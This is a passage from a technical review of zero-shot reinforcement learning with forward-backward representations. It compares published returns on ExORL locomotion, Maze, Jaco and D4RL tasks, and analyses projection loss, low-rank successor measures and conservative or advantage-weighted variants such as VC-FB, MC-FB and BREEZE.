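| Cheetah | Walk backward | 793 | 499 | 981 | 937 | 742 | 798 |
| Cheetah | Run | 247 | 50 | 267 | 198 | 210 | 142 |
| Cheetah | Run backward | 185 | 90 | 238 | 221 | 157 | 146 |
| Quadruped | Stand | 815 | 720 | 924 | 963 | 287 | 231 |
| Quadruped | Walk | 528 | 410 | 712 | 524 | 280 | 135 |
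| Quadruped | Run | 429 | 399 | 476 | 491 | 137 | 125 |
| Quadruped | Jump | 651 | 490 | 649 | 718 | 183 | 177 |
| Maze | 20 goals | 710 | 707 | 410 | 432 | 326 | 571 |

FB has the higher average in 28 of the 39 comparisons. It leads on all 13 tasks with the RND buffer, nine with Proto and only six with APS. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as 710 against 707 in Maze, but others are very large. The Laplacian agent got less than half of FB's return on Walker's walking task with APS, and less than half of FB's average over the four Cheetah tasks with RND. In Maze with Proto, however, FB got only 57% of the Laplacian agent's return.

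Individual agents can also score far from these averages. For Cheetah walking backward on RND data, Touati and colleagues give FB's average as 793 with a standard error of 66. With ten seeds, this implies a standard deviation of about 210 across pretrained agents, so a single FB agent could easily score 600 or close to the maximum. With APS data, the standard error on the same task is only 1, so practically every agent succeeds.

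### Low returns and large gaps

FB's lowest returns in the table appear to be on running tasks. Its return of 388 on Walker running doesn't necessarily mean a large gap with offline TD3, which may have done little better. Touati and colleagues show TD3's return for each task only in plots, so their printed numbers aren't enough to calculate the exact fraction of TD3's return that FB reached on each task.

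The topline, offline TD3, cannot return more than 1,000, so a zero-shot agent's return divided by 1,000 is a lower bound on its normalised score. FB therefore reached at least 82% of offline TD3's return on Walker standing with every buffer. With the APS buffer, it reached at least 98% on Cheetah walking backward and at least 92% on Quadruped standing. For Walker running with the RND buffer, the bound is only 39%.

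Yarats and colleagues also present their offline TD3 results as plots rather than tables, but they write that TD3 nearly solved standing and walking with Walker and stayed further from the optimum on running. Even when they increased the data to 10 million transitions, the gains on running began to level off before TD3 reached the optimum. The topline for running is therefore probably well below 1,000, so FB's return is a larger fraction of the topline than of 1,000. Their standard protocol used a fifth as much data and half as many training steps as Touati and colleagues used, so the returns from one experiment cannot serve as toplines for the other.

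The overall percentage supports the same conclusion. FB's average return on RND is about 620 if each environment counts equally. If this is 85% of the topline, offline TD3 averaged very roughly 730, and its shortfall from 1,000 would be more than half of FB's.

### When other features got more from the same buffer

Another way to test whether the data limited FB is to train a different zero-shot agent on the same buffer. If that agent collects more return than FB, the buffer contained enough information for the higher return, regardless of how well TD3 did on it.

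Other agents often outscored FB. For running with Cheetah on the APS buffer, the inverse-dynamics agent scored 432 and FB scored 267. The standard errors are 8 and 33, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. For running backward on the Proto buffer, the same two agents scored 329 and 157. For Quadruped jumping on the RND buffer, FB scored 651, while the next-state agent scored 806 and even the agent with random features scored 770.

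That last result surprised Touati and colleagues, and it extended beyond jumping. Random features had the highest average return on Quadruped of all eleven methods, so FB gained nothing measurable there from learning its features. On Walker, however, random features were among the worst. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found the same weakness on Walker. An untrained network scored 392, 194 and 75 for standing, walking and running, while FB scored 918, 779 and 381.

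The agents are specialised, and none of them won on most of the 39 combinations of task and buffer. FB and the inverse-dynamics agent each had the highest average return nine times, the next-state agent did seven times, and six other agents shared the remaining 14 wins. The inverse-dynamics agent's nine wins all came on the APS and Proto buffers, and eight of them were on Cheetah tasks.

FB is far from the best agent on most tasks, but choosing a better one would require knowing in advance which features suit the environment. Even with that knowledge, the benefit would be modest on average. Picking the best agent for each environment would raise the average return by about 6% on Cheetah and Quadruped, 21% in Maze and not at all on Walker.

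### Which environments have the largest gap?

The best zero-shot return on a buffer can substitute for the missing toplines. The next table shows FB's return on each task as a fraction of the highest return that any of the eleven agents got from the same buffer, averaged over the tasks in each environment.

| Environment | RND | APS | Proto | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 97% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
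| Quadruped | 86% | 94% | 72% | 84% |
| Cheetah | 100% | 78% | 70% | 83% |
| Maze | 94% | 94% | 57% | 82% |

These percentages average to 86%, not far from FB's 81% against offline TD3. The substitute is less reliable for single cells. FB had the highest return on all four Cheetah tasks with RND, so it scores 100% there by construction, though TD3 may well have done better. On RND as a whole, FB scores 94% against the substitute and 85% against the real topline. Luck also slightly inflates the best return among several agents, though the standard errors are mostly small compared with the gaps.

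The gap is smallest on average for Walker, where the result barely changes with the buffer. FB reaches about 94% of the best agent's return on both Walker running and Walker walking, although its average return for running is less than half of its return for walking.

On Cheetah, FB seems to do worse at faster gaits. It gets 95% of the best return for walking and 92% for walking backward, but 75% for running and 69% for running backward. Its results on Quadruped are more even, at 97% for walking, 82% for both standing and running, and 76% for jumping.

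Maze comes last because of the Proto buffer. On the other two buffers, FB's score in Maze is within about 6% of the best agent's. Without Proto, Cheetah and Quadruped have slightly larger gaps than Maze, so the order of the last three environments is uncertain.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* does list offline TD3's return for every task. However, it does so only for agents that learned from 100,000 transitions, a fiftieth of what Touati and colleagues used on the robots. It also replaces Cheetah with the Jaco arm, has Quadruped roll over or escape from a maze instead of walking and running, and uses four Maze goals rather than 20. The buffers come from RND, the skill-learning method DIAYN, and random actions. There are five seeds, and each agent reports its best version from training. Summing the returns over tasks and buffers gives the following fractions of offline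 TD3:

| Environment | Offline TD3, average return | FB | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 166 | 122% | 70% |
| Quadruped | 245 | 72% | 52% |
| Maze | 333 | 24% | 27% |

The order is the same as in the previous table, with Walker first and Maze last, but the differences are much larger. On the DIAYN data, TD3 scored about 800 on two of the Maze goals, while FB scored 0 on both. The Jaco arm is missing because TD3 averaged only 6 there, too low for a meaningful ratio.

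The 122% on Walker is relative to a topline that was itself weak with so little data, so it does not mean that FB had mastered the task. For standing, the topline scored 362 on the RND sample and FB scored 558, while FB trained on the full RND buffer scored 890. The comparison supports the claim that FB loses least on Walker, but it does not show how much FB loses there with ample data.

The paper reports that FB reaches 80% of offline TD3's performance and describes this as roughly in line with the earlier 85%. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because the overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Adding up all the returns in the paper's table, including Jaco, gives 63%. In individual environments, FB's return ranges from a quarter of TD3's to more than TD3's.

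Another test by Touati and colleagues gives actual fractions of offline TD3's score on the full RND buffer, though not for FB. They took an agent trained only to reach goals and gave it other rewards by adding up goal descriptions, each weighted by its reward. It reached 84% of TD3's score in Maze, 62% on Quadruped, 17% on Walker and 2% on Cheetah. The method is not guaranteed to work for such rewards, so its low scores on Walker and Cheetah are unsurprising. Its 62% on Quadruped, like the success of random features there, suggests that a good Quadruped score is weak evidence of a good zero-shot agent; Walker and Cheetah distinguish the methods better.

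### Repeats since 2023

Other groups have since obtained similar FB returns on Walker. The table compares the original RND results with two later sets. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* also trained FB on the full RND buffer. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* trained it on ExORL data with four seeds and a 512-entry task vector, about ten times as long as the original.

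| Walker task | Touati and colleagues | *Low Quality Data* | *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 890 | 928 | 918 |
| Walk | 760 | 821 | 779 |
| Run | 388 | 281 | 381 |

FB's Walker results for standing and walking agree within about 8% across different implementations, while those for running vary more. Its Maze results are much less consistent. On the full RND buffer, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* reports returns of 612 and 268 for two of its four goals and 0 for the other two, an average of 220. Touati and colleagues reported an average of 710 over their 20 goals. The choice of goals may explain part of this difference, but FB's Maze results clearly deserve less confidence than its Walker results.

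These repeats cover only FB's scores, not those of the reward-trained agent in the ratio. Recent papers tend to compare zero-shot agents with each other instead of with a reward-trained one. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* compares its method with FB and two newer zero-shot methods, PSM and HILP. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests 16 ExORL tasks and compares its agent with FB, two other zero-shot agents and two methods that briefly adapt a pretrained agent. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues compare six zero-shot methods. Jeen's thesis does include offline TD3, which is trained for each reward, but it describes the comparison in almost the same words as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, which he co-wrote, so it probably reports the same experiment.

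None of these papers reports a newer percentage to compare with the 81%. Producing one would take a fairly modest amount of compute. At four hours per agent, training offline TD3 on the twelve locomotion tasks with three buffers and ten seeds would take 1,440 GPU-hours, or two and a half days on 24 GPUs.

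## Why do some tasks lose more return than others?

A zero-shot agent can do badly because the recorded data lacks the states it needs, but another zero-shot agent often earned far more return than FB from the same data. On those tasks, FB must lose return somewhere between processing the reward and choosing an action. FB compresses the reward into a short task vector, which discards some of the reward information. It also approximates the long-term dynamics with a low-rank model, and its networks still have errors after training.

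The effect of compression can be separated from the effect of training errors. Let $\hat r=\varphi^{\top}z_r$ be the projected reward, the closest approximation to $r$ that the features can express. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on reward $r$, and let $\pi^*_r$ be the best policy for $r$. The agent's shortfall is then

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi_{z_r})=\big[J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r})\big]+\big[J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r})-J_r(\pi_{z_r})\big].$$

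The first bracket is the projection loss, which would remain even if every network were exact. The second is the learning loss. A successor-feature agent trains its policies directly on projected rewards, so a perfectly trained one would have no learning loss. FB instead defines its policies through $F$, and Ollivier points out that these policies are optimal for the projected rewards only if $F$ is trained perfectly.

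### A ring where projection loses everything

In one example, an agent moves on a ring of eight cells, numbered from −3 to 4, and has to go left or right at every step. The reward is +1 at cell 0, −1 at cell 1 and zero elsewhere. The best policy alternates between cells 0 and −1 and earns 1 every second step.

Suppose a successor-feature agent uses the cosine and sine of the position as its two features, has data that cover the ring evenly, and makes no learning errors. Its task vector is

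$$z_r=\tfrac14\big[\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)\big]\approx(0.07,\,-0.18).$$

Multiplying this by the features of each cell gives the projected reward. The table also shows the result of adding the sine and cosine of twice the angle, and then of three times the angle.

| Cell | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected, 2 features | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
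| Projected, 4 features | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.43 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Projected, 6 features | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The two features change slowly around the ring, so the reward at cell 0 and the penalty at cell 1 nearly cancel in the projection. This leaves a weak slope that peaks at cells −1 and −2 instead of at 0. The agent therefore alternates between those two cells and earns nothing, even though the same two features are enough to reach any single cell. The projection keeps only 7% of the reward's mean square, compared with 25% for a single goal on this ring.

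With four features, the projected reward is highest at −1 and 0, so the agent alternates between them, which is the best policy because the agent can't stay still. If it could stay still, it would stop at −1 and again receive no reward, and it would need six features to stop at 0. The number of features a task requires therefore depends on the available actions as well as the reward.

Touati and Ollivier saw a milder version of this in their experiments, where agents kept their long-range behaviour but rewards were blurred locally. Projection should therefore reduce return most when the reward changes sharply over a short distance, such as when a target is next to an obstacle. Rewards for standing upright or moving forward change more gradually.

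### Why coordinates failed in Maze

The clearest failure in the experiments of Touati and colleagues was in Maze. On the RND buffer, the four agents whose features encode or predict states returned between 4 and 8, while FB returned 710. Touati and colleagues believe that nothing in training pushed these agents' networks to learn more than the coordinates $(x,y)$, whose weighted sums always peak at the edge of the maze.

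For example, in a square maze with its centre at $(0,0)$ and corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, a goal at $(0.5,0.5)$ gives a projected reward proportional to $x+y$ if the data cover the square evenly. This reward is highest at $(1,1)$, so the agent goes past the goal and stays in the corner. A goal at $(0.9,0.9)$ gives the same reward up to a constant factor, and therefore the same policy.

The two task vectors still differ in length, so they contain enough information to tell the goals apart. Ollivier points out more generally that with features like $(x,y)$, the task vector for a goal identifies it exactly. If designers knew that every task would be to reach a goal, they could train the policy for each vector to go to the matching goal. Successor-feature methods instead train it for the linear reward. This choice is best on average under a white-noise prior but poor for reaching goals.

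Coordinates can work well as an input. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave the backward network $B$ only the agent's $(x,y)$ position, while $F$ received the full image. $B$ can compute many non-linear features from those two numbers, so in principle FB can handle any reward that depends on position.

Touati and colleagues checked the explanation for Maze by measuring how many feature dimensions each agent used, which they did by counting the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^{\top}]$ above a small threshold. In Maze, the four failed agents and the one with random features used between 15% and 38% of their 100 dimensions, while FB and the other successful agents used all of them.

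This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since even 15 dimensions are many more than two. In other environments, an agent can use few of its dimensions and still do well. On Quadruped with RND data, the next-state agent used only 15% of its 50 dimensions and averaged 702, while FB used all 50 and averaged 606. The inverse-dynamics agent used 30% and averaged 198. Performance depends on which rewards the dimensions can express. When Touati and colleagues drew the Maze features as two-dimensional maps, the autoencoder's maps showed a recognisable picture of the maze, yet it failed. The Laplacian features succeeded, although their maps showed no recognisable picture.

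### What a low-rank model keeps

FB's features come from a low-rank model of the successor measure. Such a model approximates long-run transitions better than single steps. A robot's state hardly changes in one step, so the one-step transition matrix $P$ is close to the identity matrix. A low-rank model approximates the identity poorly because it has to discard most patterns, while the identity leaves them all unchanged.

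Slowly changing patterns dominate the sum over many steps, so a model can drop the others with little loss of accuracy. Touati and colleagues use the example of random steps on a ring of 100 positions. For this example with $\gamma=0.99$, one can calculate that the best rank-11 model captures about 97% of the long-run matrix, measured by the sum of squared entries, but only 22% of the one-step matrix. Successor features built from the one-step factorisation would be optimal for every reward if the one-step matrix $P$ had low rank. On Cheetah with RND data, their returns on the four tasks were between 2 and 29, compared with 185 to 827 for FB.

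The missing 3% still matters because it consists of the rapidly changing patterns that distinguish a cell from its neighbours. The agent on the eight-cell ring was missing these patterns. Blurred rewards and low rank are largely the same limitation.

The calculation also covers only one policy, and FB has to use the same $B$ for all of them. A low-rank model can be excellent for each policy separately but too small for all of them together. Cetin and colleagues note that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the successor measure of each policy is almost rank one, because the starting point hardly affects where the agent spends its time in the long run. But different policies end up in different places. On a clock face with twelve positions, the policy "go to 3 and stay" needs only one backward feature, which marks position 3, but the twelve policies of this kind need twelve features in total.

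### Letting the features depend on the task

Cetin and colleagues tested directly whether a fixed set of features limits FB. Their auto-regressive features split the task vector into blocks and calculate them in order:

$$z_1=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_1(s)],\qquad z_2=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_2(s,z_1)],\qquad z_3=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_3(s,z_1,z_2)],\ \dots$$

The first block works as in ordinary FB. If it shows that the reward lies in the top-left corner, the second block can use features that describe that corner in detail. The agent still does not train on the reward, but it has to run the backward network several times to find $z$. The optimality theorem still holds if the factorisation is exact.

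In theory this greatly extends what the task vector can express. Cetin and colleagues prove that in a finite environment two blocks can approximate any continuous mapping from rewards to task vectors, as long as the zero reward maps to zero. But the first block in their proof stores the whole reward, using one number per state, which limits the construction's practical use. With a vector of 128 numbers, some different rewards must still share the same code.

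The main test used the Jaco arm, whose tasks require spatial precision. The agents trained on RND data and then had to reach eight targets, four in the corners of the workspace and four chosen at random. An episode lasts 250 steps, and each step with the gripper near the target earns a reward of about 1. The second column in the table shows results for ordinary FB. The others use a version of FB that trains $F$ and the policy differently, including with advantage weighting, which favours recorded actions with high estimated value.

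| Length of task vector | FB | FB, changed training | The same, 4 blocks | The same, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31.4 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| 128 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 71.8 |
| 256 | 30.1 | 49.5 | 82.9 | 80.9 |

Cetin and colleagues report a benefit of about 15% from auto-regressive features, based on comparing four blocks with none at length 128. This seems a fair summary, but the benefit depends on the settings. Eight blocks brought no benefit at that length, while four blocks raised the return by two thirds at length 256. Part of that larger gain may come from unstable training, since the agents without blocks varied widely between seeds at the longer length.

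At length 128, four blocks raised the average for the random targets from 78 to 95, but only from 67 to 70 for the corners. The two top corners stayed at 57 and 48, far below the other targets. More flexible features hardly helped the targets that lost most, so those losses probably have another cause, such as too few recordings of the arm in these corners.

The effect was smaller on locomotion. Cetin and colleagues trained agents on MOOD, a dataset that pools the training runs of several TD3 agents, each with its own task. On those tasks, adding four blocks changed the average return by less than 3% in every environment. On new tasks, it raised the average by 17% for Quadruped, 9% for Walker and 3% for Cheetah, but did not change it for Humanoid. On RND data, five of the six averages fell slightly.

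Cetin and colleagues infer from this that the model's expressivity is probably not the main limit in these environments. They say the environments may be too simple, or the recordings too limited, for the extra expressivity to matter. The new features may also make training noisier, which could hide some of their benefit. $F$ and $B$ now have to share the same task vector, so each batch of training data uses one random vector instead of a different one for every transition. However, ordinary features with one vector per batch did only slightly worse than usual, so this effect is probably small.

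The inference is convincing for locomotion, where the rewards are mostly smooth and a linear encoding should work well. It is less convincing for reaching precise positions, but even there changes to training mattered more than the encoding. With a task vector of length 128 and the same linear encoding, those changes raised Jaco's average from 33 to 72, and auto-regressive features added another 10 points. Quadrupling the length of ordinary FB's task vector, which also lets it express more rewards, brought no improvement.

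### Errors in the networks

Touati and colleagues report that the main difficulty was learning $\psi$, $F$ and their policies, which all eleven agents have to do. The features were easier to learn, and the losses for their networks fell smoothly until they converged and were not very sensitive to the settings.

Some of their design choices show that errors in these networks reduce return. Performance improved when they switched from training $\psi$ to predict every feature separately to training only the combination $\psi^{\top}z$ that the policy uses. The switch didn't change the task vector or the rewards it can express, so the improvement must have come from lower learning loss. A similar addition to FB's objective made only a modest difference. Training became unstable when the networks took in the state, action and task vector together, without first processing the state with the action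 and the state with the task vector in separate layers.

FB keeps two estimates of $F$ to guard against overestimation. In the original version, the networks that produce them share most of their layers, and the training target uses the lower prediction. Cetin and colleagues made the networks fully separate and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes raised ordinary FB's return from 318 to 764 on Quadruped walking and from 234 to 924 on a Cheetah headstand task. Neither change affects how FB encodes the reward. The humanoid's return stayed near zero, so better estimates of $F$ were not enough in every case.

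Cheetah also provides an indirect test on the original data. Its rewards for walking forward and backward are nearly mirror images, so if a weighted sum of the features can express forward speed, flipping the signs of the weights expresses backward speed equally well. Yet on the APS buffer, the autoencoder agent returned 404 for walking forward and 982 for walking backward, and the next-state agent returned 287 and 985. The recordings were good enough for both directions, since the inverse-dynamics agent returned 928 and 986. The simplest explanation is that the first two agents learned poor values or policies for moving forward, although their features may also have encoded forward speed badly.

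Projection does not easily explain why FB loses more on running than on walking either. Cheetah's two forward rewards differ only in the speed that earns full marks, 2 or 10 metres per second. If the features can express speed, both rewards project to something like "go faster", and an agent that does this well will do well on both tasks, though running requires more speed. FB's average return on forward running was about 241 out of 1,000, which corresponds to an average speed of roughly 2.4 metres per second. That speed would earn nearly full marks on walking but earns only about a quarter of the maximum on running. Because the walking reward is capped at 2 metres per second, any weakness in control above that speed lowers only the running return.

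## What happens when the training data are small or narrow?

FB gets its best results from buffers of millions of transitions recorded by exploration algorithms, but real-world datasets tend to be small and homogeneous, as Jeen points out in his thesis. A building's heating controller, for example, logs the same routine over and over, and letting it try random settings for months would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

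On small or narrow datasets, plain FB often performs very poorly, sometimes earning a return near zero where a reward-trained agent does well. Much of this loss comes from a problem that also affects reward-trained offline agents, and researchers already had remedies for it in those agents.

### Values that are too high for every task

FB's training target uses an action that may not be in the data. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm adjusts $F$ at $s$ using its prediction at $s'$ for the action that the current policy selects there. As with other offline agents, this is often an unfamiliar action with an overestimated value, and the error spreads from $s'$ to $s$ and on to earlier states. If every step adds an error of $b$, the total grows to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $49b$ with $\gamma=0.98$.

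A reward-trained agent has this problem for one policy, but FB has it for every task vector, because different vectors call for different actions in the same state. For example, a recording of a robot that learned to walk forward contains many actions useful for walking forward, but it may not contain the actions needed to walk backward or lie down. The value estimates for those policies are therefore mostly extrapolation.

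In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Tom Bewley and Jonathan Cullen measured the effect in Maze. FB's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, even though the agents' actual returns were low. In a second test, they deleted from the RND buffer every action that pushed the point mass left. The remaining data were still enough to reach two goals from the top left corner, but after a million training steps FB reached neither.

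Agents also predict wrong values when data are plentiful, but the errors often do little harm. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues examined FB agents trained on Walker's full RND buffer. Many of the predicted successor measures were enormous, and quite a few were negative, which is impossible because they measure time spent in a state. Yet FB's average return on this buffer was 661, not far below the 693 of their own method, BREEZE. As on the clock face, a policy only needs to rank the actions correctly. Overestimation probably does the most damage when the data cover only some of the available actions, because the errors then change the ranking.

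### Penalties on unfamiliar actions

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen took their remedy from CQL, the offline algorithm that lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. Their value-conservative FB (VC-FB) adds a penalty to FB's loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the distribution $\mu$ spread out, the penalty is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\mu,\;z}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D,\;z}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\big]\Big).$$

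Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, and $\mu$ gives more weight to the actions with the highest predicted values. The first average lowers those values, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. If the recorded actions already have the highest values, the two nearly cancel. CQL applies this kind of penalty for a single reward, whereas VC-FB draws a random task vector for each transition.

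Fixed values of the weight $\alpha$ worked in some environments and failed in others, so the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ during training. It keeps $\alpha$ near zero until the gap between the two averages exceeds a budget, which was 50 on ExORL, and then raises it as the gap grows.

Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) replaces the last $z$ in each term with $B(s_+)$, where $s_+$ is a random recorded state. This lowers the predicted time in every future state after an unfamiliar action. The lower prediction reduces the action's value only if rewards are never negative, which the method assumes. If the reward were a fixed penalty per step, an action followed by almost no predicted time in any state would look like the best choice.

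VC-FB reached both goals in the maze whose training data had no left actions. Its penalties slow training, which takes about 12 GPU-hours per environment instead of four.

The main test used the samples of 100,000 transitions on which FB had fallen far behind offline TD3 in Maze. Its three buffers and 17 tasks give 51 combinations. The paper lists these overall returns:

| Agent | Trained on the task's reward? | Interquartile mean | Mean |
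|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian successor features | No | 92 | 87 |
| FB | No | 99 | 118 |
| CQL | Yes | 128 | 138 |
| MC-FB | No | 136 | 142 |
| VC-FB | No | 148 | 154 |

VC-FB's interquartile mean is about 50% higher than FB's and 16% higher than CQL's (20% according to the paper's text), even though CQL trained separately on each task with full access to that task's reward. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen call this result surprising and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first time a multitask offline agent has outperformed its single-task counterpart.

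### How strong was CQL?

CQL is a rather weak baseline on exploratory data, where Yarats and colleagues found that plain TD3 usually did better. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen also trained offline TD3 on every task but left it out of their main comparison because CQL beat it in aggregate. That result depends on how the returns are averaged. A simple average of the published task returns is about 191 for TD3 and 156 for VC-FB, which is 82% of TD3's return.

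TD3's lead comes entirely from the DIAYN recordings of Quadruped and Maze, where it scored extremely well. On the other 42 combinations, VC-FB averages 132 and TD3 113. An interquartile mean discards the highest quarter of scores, so TD3's best results have little effect on it. Both kinds of average are legitimate, but the claim that a zero-shot agent surpassed agents that saw the task in advance holds for CQL and not clearly for TD3.

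CQL also had less favourable settings. It used a fixed penalty weight of 0.01, taken from ExORL, whereas VC-FB adjusted its weight because fixed weights had worked badly. CQL's scores on the D4RL benchmark in the same paper raise further doubts. They total 306 over six datasets, while the CQL scores that Cetin and colleagues collected from the literature for the same robots and kinds of data total 440. Different versions of the datasets may explain part of the gap.

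The evidence for VC-FB is strongest on Walker with the RND sample, where it averaged 394, compared with 252 for FB, 205 for TD3 and 187 for CQL, and had the highest return of the four on every task. Most other returns were low for every agent. The maximum return outside Jaco is 1,000, so overall averages around 150 mean that both the zero-shot and the reward-trained agents mostly failed.

On D4RL, where the data come from agents pursuing the test task, CQL stayed ahead with an overall score of 48, compared with 34 for VC-FB, 28 for MC-FB and 5 for FB. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen think such narrow data require a more careful choice of penalty weight.

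### Which penalty is safer?

VC-FB's advantage over MC-FB on small samples seems to come from how each method chooses its task vectors. VC-FB draws its vectors from the whole range used in training, while MC-FB takes some of its vectors from recorded states. A third variant, which took all of its vectors from recorded states, scored 108, compared with 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB. A small sample contains few kinds of states, so vectors based on them probably leave the values for many other tasks unchecked.

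With more data, the policy's preferred actions are more likely to be in the buffer, and the penalties matter less. As the RND sample grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, the gap between plain and conservative FB narrowed. On the full buffers, the interquartile means were 256 for FB, 267 for VC-FB and 271 for MC-FB. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen conclude that conservatism does not reduce performance when data are plentiful.

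The individual tasks don't support this for VC-FB. On the full DIAYN buffer, its average return on Quadruped was 266, while FB's was 544. Across all 17 tasks with that buffer, the plain average was 285 for FB and 212 for VC-FB, even though the reported interquartile mean was slightly higher for VC-FB (280, against 269 for FB). These results used only three seeds, and VC-FB's Quadruped returns varied widely, so the true loss may be smaller. MC-FB averaged 547 on the same Quadruped tasks and looks like the safer choice for a large buffer.

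### Imitating the better recorded actions

Cetin and colleagues add no penalty to FB's loss and change how the policy learns instead. Plain FB trains its policy to choose whatever action $F$ rates highest. With advantage weighting, the policy imitates recorded actions, but it imitates the ones with high estimated value much more strongly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D,\;z}\big[w(s,a,z)\,\log \pi_z(a\mid s)\big],\qquad w(s,a,z)\propto\exp\big(A(s,a,z)/\beta\big).$$

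The advantage $A$ is the action's predicted value, $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$, minus the average predicted value of the policy's own actions in that state. The same recorded step forward can therefore have a large weight when $z$ encodes walking forward and a tiny one when $z$ encodes walking backward. The temperature $\beta$ determines how selective the imitation is. If the advantages of two actions differ by 1, the better action counts 2.7 times as much with $\beta=1$ but only 1.1 times as much with $\beta=10$, which is almost the same as copying all recorded actions equally.

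A policy that stays close to recorded actions also corrects the training target, because the action it proposes at $s'$ then has some support in the data. When the trained agent acts, it samples 50 actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest predicted value. Cetin and colleagues added this step because their policy is a bell curve over actions. If pushing hard left and pushing hard right are both good, a bell curve fitted to both has its peak between them, at an action that may be useless.

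BREEZE, the method of Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, addresses that weakness by using a diffusion model as its policy. The model starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several steps, and it can represent separate good actions without averaging them. BREEZE again weights the recorded actions by their advantage, and the agent picks the most promising of several candidates.

BREEZE also changes how $F$ learns. In part of the loss, it replaces the value of the policy's preferred action with $V(s',z)$, an estimate of the best value among recorded actions. It learns $V$ by a regression that penalizes an underestimate 99 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. For example, if a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, $V$ settles at 9.9. This comes close to taking the maximum without evaluating any unrecorded action. BREEZE also uses attention-based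 networks for $F$ and $B$. Enlarging the original networks had brought no measurable gain.

### What BREEZE gains on full and small buffers

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues tested BREEZE on the full RND, APS, Proto and DIAYN buffers, and then on samples of 100,000 transitions. The table shows their published returns, averaged over the four buffers.

| Environment | Data | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
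|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Full | 542 | 505 | 527 | 614 |
| Walker | 100,000 | 313 | 372 | 334 | 487 |
| Quadruped | Full | 531 | 492 | 551 | 620 |
| Quadruped | 100,000 | 252 | 245 | 242 | 414 |
| Jaco | Full | 24 | 26 | 25 | 92 |
| Jaco | 100,000 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 31 |

BREEZE improves on FB most when data are scarce. With full buffers, its returns are 13% higher than FB's on Walker and 17% higher on Quadruped. With small samples, they are 56% and 64% higher. On the full RND buffer for Walker, BREEZE scored 693 and FB 661, a difference of only 5%. BREEZE did worse than FB on only one small sample, Proto Quadruped, where it scored 181 and FB 198.

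These results are less favourable to the CQL-style penalties than the original results. VC-FB still improved on FB by 19% on small samples of Walker data, but neither penalty helped on Quadruped.

Every method has low returns on Jaco. If an episode lasts 250 steps, as in Cetin and colleagues' tests, BREEZE's return of 92 means that the gripper spent perhaps a third of the episode near the target.

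Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues did not include a reward-trained agent, so their returns can't be converted directly into fractions of a topline. A rough comparison is possible for Walker with the RND sample, because plain FB scored about the same in their experiments (264) as in those of Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (252). BREEZE scored 525, more than twice the 205 that Jeen, Bewley and Cullen reported for offline TD3. However, TD3 has neither a diffusion policy nor any protection against unfamiliar actions. A reward-trained agent with BREEZE's improvements might well do better than BREEZE, but neither group tested one.

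The diffusion policy mattered more on Quadruped than on Walker. When Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues replaced it with a bell-curve policy, Quadruped's return on RND fell from 725 to 530, below plain FB's 671, while Walker's rose slightly from 693 to 707. They used three seeds for this test and also changed how they scaled the data. The main drawback of a diffusion policy is that it takes more computation, because it needs several steps to produce each action.

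### D4RL

The D4RL benchmark provides the most direct comparison with strong reward-trained agents on narrow data. Its locomotion tasks reward three bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) for moving forward, and each body has three main kinds of dataset. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data contain everything that agent had experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" data mix its behaviour with an expert's. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

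The next table shows the total of the three scores for each body. FB-AW is FB with advantage weighting, and FB-AWARE also has auto-regressive features. IQL and XQL were trained on the reward, and their scores come from earlier publications.

| Body | FB | FB-AW | FB-AWARE | IQL | XQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 171.5 | 212.3 | 213.6 | 178.3 | 187.7 |
| Hopper | 19.1 | 202.1 | 211.7 | 252.5 | 286.1 |
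| Walker2d | 10.7 | 281.8 | 294.2 | 261.8 | 279.1 |
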